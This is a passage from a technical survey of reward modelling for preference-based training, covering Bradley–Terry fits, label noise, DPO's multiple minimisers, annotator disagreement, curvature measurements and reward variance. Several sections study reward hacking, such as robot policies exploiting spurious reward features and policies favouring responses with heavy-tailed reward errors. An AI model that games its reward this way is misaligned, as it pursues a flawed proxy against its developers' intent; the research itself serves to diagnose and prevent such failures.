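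These results show which objective works better on noisy labels, but not whether either network found its global minimum. The set-up would allow a partial test of this, because the lowest possible expected loss can be calculated from the golden model's known choice probabilities. A network whose loss was close to that value could not be stuck in a bad minimum. If its loss were much higher, it might be stuck, or its embeddings might lack the necessary information. Sun and colleagues report the quality of the chosen responses instead of this comparison.

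The second comparison was between pairs of responses to the same prompt and pairs of responses to different prompts. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in score, so their labels contain fewer errors. For instance, if β = 1 and the scores for each prompt are normally distributed with variance 1, the gap between two responses to the same prompt has variance 2, and 72.5 per cent of labels are correct. (The paper gives 67.5 per cent, which corresponds to a gap with variance 1.) If the prompts' average scores also have variance 1, comparing responses across prompts raises the share of correct labels to 77.8 per cent.

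Sun and colleagues found that cross-prompt pairs improved reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were alike. They generated ten responses per prompt and ranked them. Training on the two middle-ranked responses to each prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, whereas cross-prompt pairs gave substantial improvements. When they compared the best response with the worst, cross-prompt pairs brought little benefit but did no evident harm. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had gaps about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so such small gaps may be common.

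Similar responses have noisier labels and, as Xie and colleagues found, tend to produce smaller gradients. The experiment does not separate these effects. Both are problems of weak information along some directions rather than spurious minima. It is also unclear whether the benefit would carry over to human annotators, because a golden model scores responses to all prompts on one numerical scale, while a person may have no clear preference between a good poem and a correct proof.

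### Measured curvature

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, often called the sharpness, limits the step size. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the step size exceeds 2 divided by this eigenvalue. Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) explains that the limit then depends on the Hessian after the same rescaling. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of either version of the Hessian for a full Bradley–Terry reward model.

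The closest measurements come from language models trained directly on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the preference loss to the policy and computes each response's score from its log-probability. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) estimated eigenvalues for the output layers of models trained with DPO and two related methods. For its own method, GAPO, the largest eigenvalue averaged 145.1 and the smallest −81.4. Negative eigenvalues might mean that training stopped near a saddle.

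There are two reasons not to draw that conclusion for reward models. First, the figures are averages of eigenvalues from separate batches. The smallest eigenvalue of an averaged Hessian is at least as high as the average of the batches' smallest eigenvalues and can be much higher, so the full loss may have less negative curvature or none.

Second, a language model's output layer differs from a reward model's scalar head. A response's log-probability is concave in the output weights because it contains the negative logarithm of a sum of exponentials. DPO subtracts the rejected response's log-probability, which adds a convex term to the gap and negative curvature to the loss. A reward model's score is linear in the weights of its head, so the loss cannot have negative curvature in those weights. It can in the lower layers, but these measurements do not cover them.

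For the scalar head, the largest curvature is at most a quarter of the mean squared representation distance, so doubling the distances quadruples this bound. The drift that Xie and colleagues observed could make an initially stable learning rate unstable, unless growing reward gaps flatten the loss at the same time.

Flatness requires a different measure, and *Patterning* (2026) uses the local learning coefficient λ. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero. If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2, and flat directions make it smaller. In the two-weight example, each minimum lies on a curve of equally good solutions, so λ is ½ instead of 1. Estimates of λ for reward models could show how loosely the comparisons constrain the weights, but none appear to have been published.

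*Patterning in Practice* sampled weights near those of a trained Gemma 2 9B reward model by adding noise to gradient steps, favouring weights with a low training loss. Across these samples, it measured how the loss on each training comparison varied with the loss on parts of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. If the two losses rise and fall together, making that comparison count more in training should lower the benchmark loss.

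They used these measurements to reweight the training data and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on the hard part of the test, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. It fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on the easy part, where style favours the correct response, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The 14.2-point gain on the hard part was nearly 12 times the standard deviation between ordinary runs with different seeds (1.2 points), so the weighting of the data affected this behaviour far more than the randomness of training did.

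The same weights also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a Llama model. If a spurious minimum caused the bias, networks of different sizes would all need to have similar minima that respond to the same change in the data. The results fit better with the specification failure described in the first section.

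## When the best fit is not the intended reward

Even if training reaches the global minimum of the preference loss on unlimited data, the learned reward can differ from the intended one, because comparisons do not determine every property of a reward and annotators may not share a single reward. A good fit to the compared responses also guarantees little about how accurately the model scores responses that only a later policy produces.

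### Which rewards fit the same comparisons

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which rewards would produce identical data. It covers tasks with many steps, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward for each transition. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for training a policy if all the rewards that fit the data have the same best policies.

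Suppose that annotators compare complete trajectories, each beginning at one of the task's initial states, and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to total discounted reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons then determine the reward up to two changes:

- adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function with the same value at all initial states;
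- changing the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach.

The first change is called potential shaping. Along a trajectory, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), so the totals of all trajectories that start in s₀ change by the same amount. For single responses to a prompt, this shifts all of the prompt's scores equally. Neither change affects the best policy in the environment where annotators made the comparisons. But if developers later use the reward in an environment where the agent can reach new transitions, the data does not constrain the reward on those transitions.

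Random errors in the labels help identify the reward. If annotators always choose the trajectory with the higher total reward, the data show only how trajectories are ordered, which may not determine the best policy when outcomes are random. For example, suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a gamble gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is better because it averages 1.5. Lowering the 3 to 1.5 keeps the outcomes in the same order but reduces the gamble's average to 0.75, so the safe action becomes better. If annotators instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, their labels distinguish the two rewards, because they would prefer the gamble's good outcome to the safe one 88 per cent of the time under the first reward and 62 per cent under the second. This works only if the errors follow the logistic function, and Skalse and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold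 exactly.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, but the gamble shows that a correct ranking is not always enough to find the best policy.

### Several minimisers in direct preference optimisation

In DPO, the score of response y is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the initial policy and β is a positive constant. The method's derivation implies that minimising the preference loss over these scores gives the policy that maximises the true reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀, a measure of how far π has moved. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that the DPO loss can have several minimisers, only one of which has scores linear in the true reward.

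If π₀ gives equal probability to three responses with true rewards of log 3, 0 and 0, and β = 1, the policy that maximises the regularised reward gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. When annotators compare only the first two responses, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, and every policy with a ratio of 3 to 1 minimises it. One such policy has probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, so it nearly always gives the third response, which no annotator has judged.

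The minimiser is unique when the Bradley–Terry fit is unique up to a shift. The shift is harmless because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1. With unlimited labels and free scores, uniqueness up to a shift requires the comparison graph to connect all the responses the policy can give. With finitely many labels, the win graph must satisfy Ford's stronger condition. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a graph-based procedure for analysing data that violate this condition.

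A language model can write far more responses than annotators can compare, so the condition fails in practice. Training can then approach different minimisers, depending on the network's shared weights, its starting point and the optimiser. Hong and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model with an energy-based model whose best fit is always unique, and report better benchmark results than with DPO.

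### Annotators who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer response A, with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B. The other 40 per cent prefer B, with a utility of 10 for B and 0 for A. If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the best fit gives A a higher reward than B by log 1.5, or about 0.41. But the average utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

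A better algorithm could not correct this. If the second group's utility for B were 1 instead of 10, the labels would be the same but A would have the higher average, 0.6 to B's 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The example depends on annotators making no errors. If each person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with that person's own utilities, the first group would choose A only 73 per cent of the time, while the second would almost always choose B. A would then win 44 per cent of comparisons, and the best fit would favour B. But if all utilities were ten times as large, errors would be rare in both groups and A would again win most comparisons.

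With more than two responses, the result also depends on the alternatives. If the scores are free and annotators compare all pairs equally often, setting the gradient to zero gives, for every response a,

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

The left-hand side increases with r(a), so the best fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify this as the Borda count, a voting rule, and prove that adding a penalty on squared scores does not change the ranking.

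For example, if 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The best fit therefore ranks B first and predicts that annotators choose B over A 58 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent do. Without C in the dataset, A would rank first. The larger group could also put A first by pretending to like B least, which would lower B's average to 40 per cent. This is a known weakness of the Borda count, which can reward participants for misreporting their preferences.

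Whether the best fit is wrong in these cases depends on the intended reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Leaving out the grants slightly helps the majority but greatly harms the low-income minority, so average utility seems a better target than the Borda count. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that average utility could be dangerous, because it would let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. The Borda count limits this influence because it averages how high each response stands in each annotator's own ranking. Average utility also requires a common scale, since multiplying one person's utilities by 100 changes none of that person's choices but can reverse which of two responses has the higher average.

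Hidden context also arises when developers merge datasets. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half separately and on the two combined, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
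|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy is a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. If the distribution is wide, annotators probably applied different standards to that response. In one version, the response itself explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for both together. Developers can rank responses by a pessimistic score, such as the first percentile of the predicted distribution. In another version, this lowered the jailbreak rate from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2 per cent.

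### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

A reward model can also fit the labels by relying on features that happen to accompany good behaviour in the data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. They generated trajectories by mixing random actions into an expert policy, labelled 52,326 pairs by true reward, and fitted a network with two hidden layers to the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

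| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the policy trained on the true reward, so reinforcement learning did not cause these failures. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun at high speed because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data. In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to assign higher reward to a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

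Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy, while larger reward models did not reliably help. Noisy labels made the policies much worse even when test accuracy remained high. In theory, Bradley–Terry noise would reveal the size of reward gaps if every pair had unlimited labels. In another feeding experiment, hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, although a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food.

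These failures occurred mainly because the training comparisons did not cover enough of the possible behaviour. The true reward generated the labels, so enough comparisons that included fast spinning would have exposed the error. Test accuracy did not reveal it because the test pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs.

Reward models for text show similar weaknesses. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that adding a sycophantic opening to some test responses lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on data like its training set and by 5.8 points on other data. Standard models also gave lower scores to longer answers in mathematics, although developers more often worry that models favour longer answers.

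Some remedies change the data or the loss, which changes the best fit. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds pairs of responses that differ mainly in superficial features and labels them as ties. The loss on a tie, −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ), is lowest when the two responses get equal rewards (Δ = 0), so it penalises any use of those features. The paper also adds pairs that differ in one relevant attribute, such as factual accuracy. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct the intent of the prompt from the response, and uses the decoder's error to regularise the reward model. The decoder picked the shorter and less sycophantic response with 87.7 per cent accuracy.

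### Low average error and a poor policy

Fluri and co-authors proved in 2024 that a reward model with low average error on the data can still lead to a poor policy. If the data distribution is fixed first and covers every possibility, a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. But if the error is fixed first, at any positive value, there are data distributions for which some reward within that error leads to a policy with high regret.

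Suppose a single prompt has finitely many possible responses. Let D(y) be the probability of response y in the data, D_min the smallest of these probabilities, and ε the average absolute error of the fitted reward under D. Choosing the response with the highest fitted score then loses at most ε/D_min in intended reward, because the errors on the chosen and best responses must add up to at least the loss. With a million possible responses, D_min is at most one in a million, so this bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if the average error is below 10⁻⁷.

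Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the fitted reward is correct except on one worthless response, which it scores at 1.01. If this response makes up one in 10,000 of the data, the average error is about 0.0001, yet the worthless response scores highest. Zhu and colleagues found a similar failure, described earlier, in which the best fit to comparisons misleads the policy because of one rarely compared response.

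With the usual penalty of β times the KL divergence from π₀, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β). If the fitted scores for a prompt span a range W, this policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(W/β). With W = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4, so a response that is very rare under π₀ stays rare. With β = 0.05, the factor is 485 million, so the limit gives no useful protection.

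Larger errors require a stronger penalty. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that a worthless response has probability 10⁻⁶ under π₀ and a fitted score of 3, while all other scores are correct and at most 1. The average error under π₀ is three in a million, but the regularised policy gives the worthless response at least 99.8 per cent of the time. To keep such a response rare, β must be well above the response's score advantage divided by log(1/π₀(y)), a ratio of at least 0.14 here. Fluri and co-authors likewise showed that a reward model with low error can still lead to high regret despite regularisation.

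*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) relates the outcome to how often very large errors occur. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward without being more useful than π₀. Suppose, for example, errors above t have probability t⁻³ under π₀. A policy that moves 1 per cent of its probability to responses with errors above 10,000 gains about 100 in average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.22. Moving 0.01 per cent to responses with errors above 100 million gains about 10,000 at a divergence below 0.005. The KL penalty becomes negligible as the reward grows, while the policy's typical behaviour hardly changes.

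Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed, the optimal policy becomes arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens. Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails. But this result does not cover errors concentrated on bad responses, as in the earlier example, where the policy fails even though the error never exceeds 3.

A penalty may also target poor coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) analyses a pessimistic policy that maximises the average fitted reward minus γ√(C(π) − 1), where γ is a positive constant and C(π) measures how poorly the data cover the policy π. If C(π) is infinite, the corresponding bound is vacuous. Penalties can also fail in practice. When Tien and colleagues added a KL penalty estimated by a trained discriminator, the robot policies became worse because they could exploit errors in the penalty as well as in the reward.

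### Accurate rewards that slow down policy training

A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still be of little use for reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to low reward variance, which means that the scores differ little across responses sampled from the policy. Because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate model can still give likely responses nearly equal scores.

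The link between reward variance and gradient size is easiest to derive for a policy with one free parameter, or logit, per response. The derivative of the average reward r̄ with respect to the logit of y is π(y)(r(y) − r̄), where π(y) is the probability of y and r(y) is its reward. The squares of these derivatives sum to at most the variance of the reward, so the norm of the gradient is at most the standard deviation. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by g, gradient ascent takes time 6.6/g to raise the probability of the better one to 90 per cent. This takes 100 times as long with a gap of 0.01 as with a gap of 1.

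For general language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

with the variance averaged over training prompts at the start. This holds for the true reward as well as for the one used in training. They also construct, for policies with free logits, a perfectly accurate reward that makes progress arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate reward strongly favours a single response that happens to be good. Which reward works better can also depend on the initial policy, since the same scores may separate one model's likely responses but not another's.

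In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. The existing reward model ArmoRM served as the true reward and labelled all comparisons. The researchers fitted five reward models, varying the share of comparisons that were between the initial policy's own responses. They built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing the ranking of responses. All rewards were on the same scale. The table shows four of these six and the true reward.

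| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the fitted models even worked better than training on the true reward. Over longer runs, fitted rewards stopped helping sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell.

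After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including the one built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation partly results from the experiment's design. High variance alone was not sufficient. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate model had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in its own score, but not in the true reward.

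Multiplying all scores by a constant raises the variance without solving the problem, because it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. Razin and colleagues found that such scaling did not change the trends. Merging the scores for several criteria into one number can lower the variance. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), the merged score had a variance of 0.10, lower than for any group of criteria separately. Developers can also address low variance by changing the policy or the prompts. In the slides *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment*, Razin reports that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning leaves fewer prompts with low variance, and lists later methods that select prompts by their reward variance.

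### When the best fit is enough

The best fit does recover the intended reward, up to a shift for each prompt, under four assumptions:

- annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with gaps taken from the intended reward;
- the reward model can represent that reward;
- for each prompt, the comparison graph connects all the responses that the policy might give;
- the number of labels for each compared pair is unlimited.

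The expected preference loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. This divergence is zero at the global minimum, so the fitted reward gap is correct for every compared pair. When the graph of compared pairs is connected, adding the gaps along a path gives the correct gap between any two responses. The fitted reward can then differ from the true reward only by a constant, which affects neither the best response nor the regularised policy.

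Some of these assumptions can be relaxed if only the ranking matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the best fit still orders responses by average utility if individual departures from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses and their distribution meets a mild condition. Their theorem assumes free scores and equally frequent pairs. For best-of-N selection, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate ranking is always optimal, whatever the gaps between scores.

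With finitely many labels, the fitted gaps are only approximately correct, and bounds such as the one in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* cover only the training pairs. Suppose the fitted gap between any two responses to a prompt is within η of the intended gap. Choosing the response with the highest fitted score then loses at most η of intended reward. The KL-regularised policy also loses at most η, measured by intended reward minus the KL penalty. The penalty is the same under both rewards, so only errors in the gaps can change how two policies compare.
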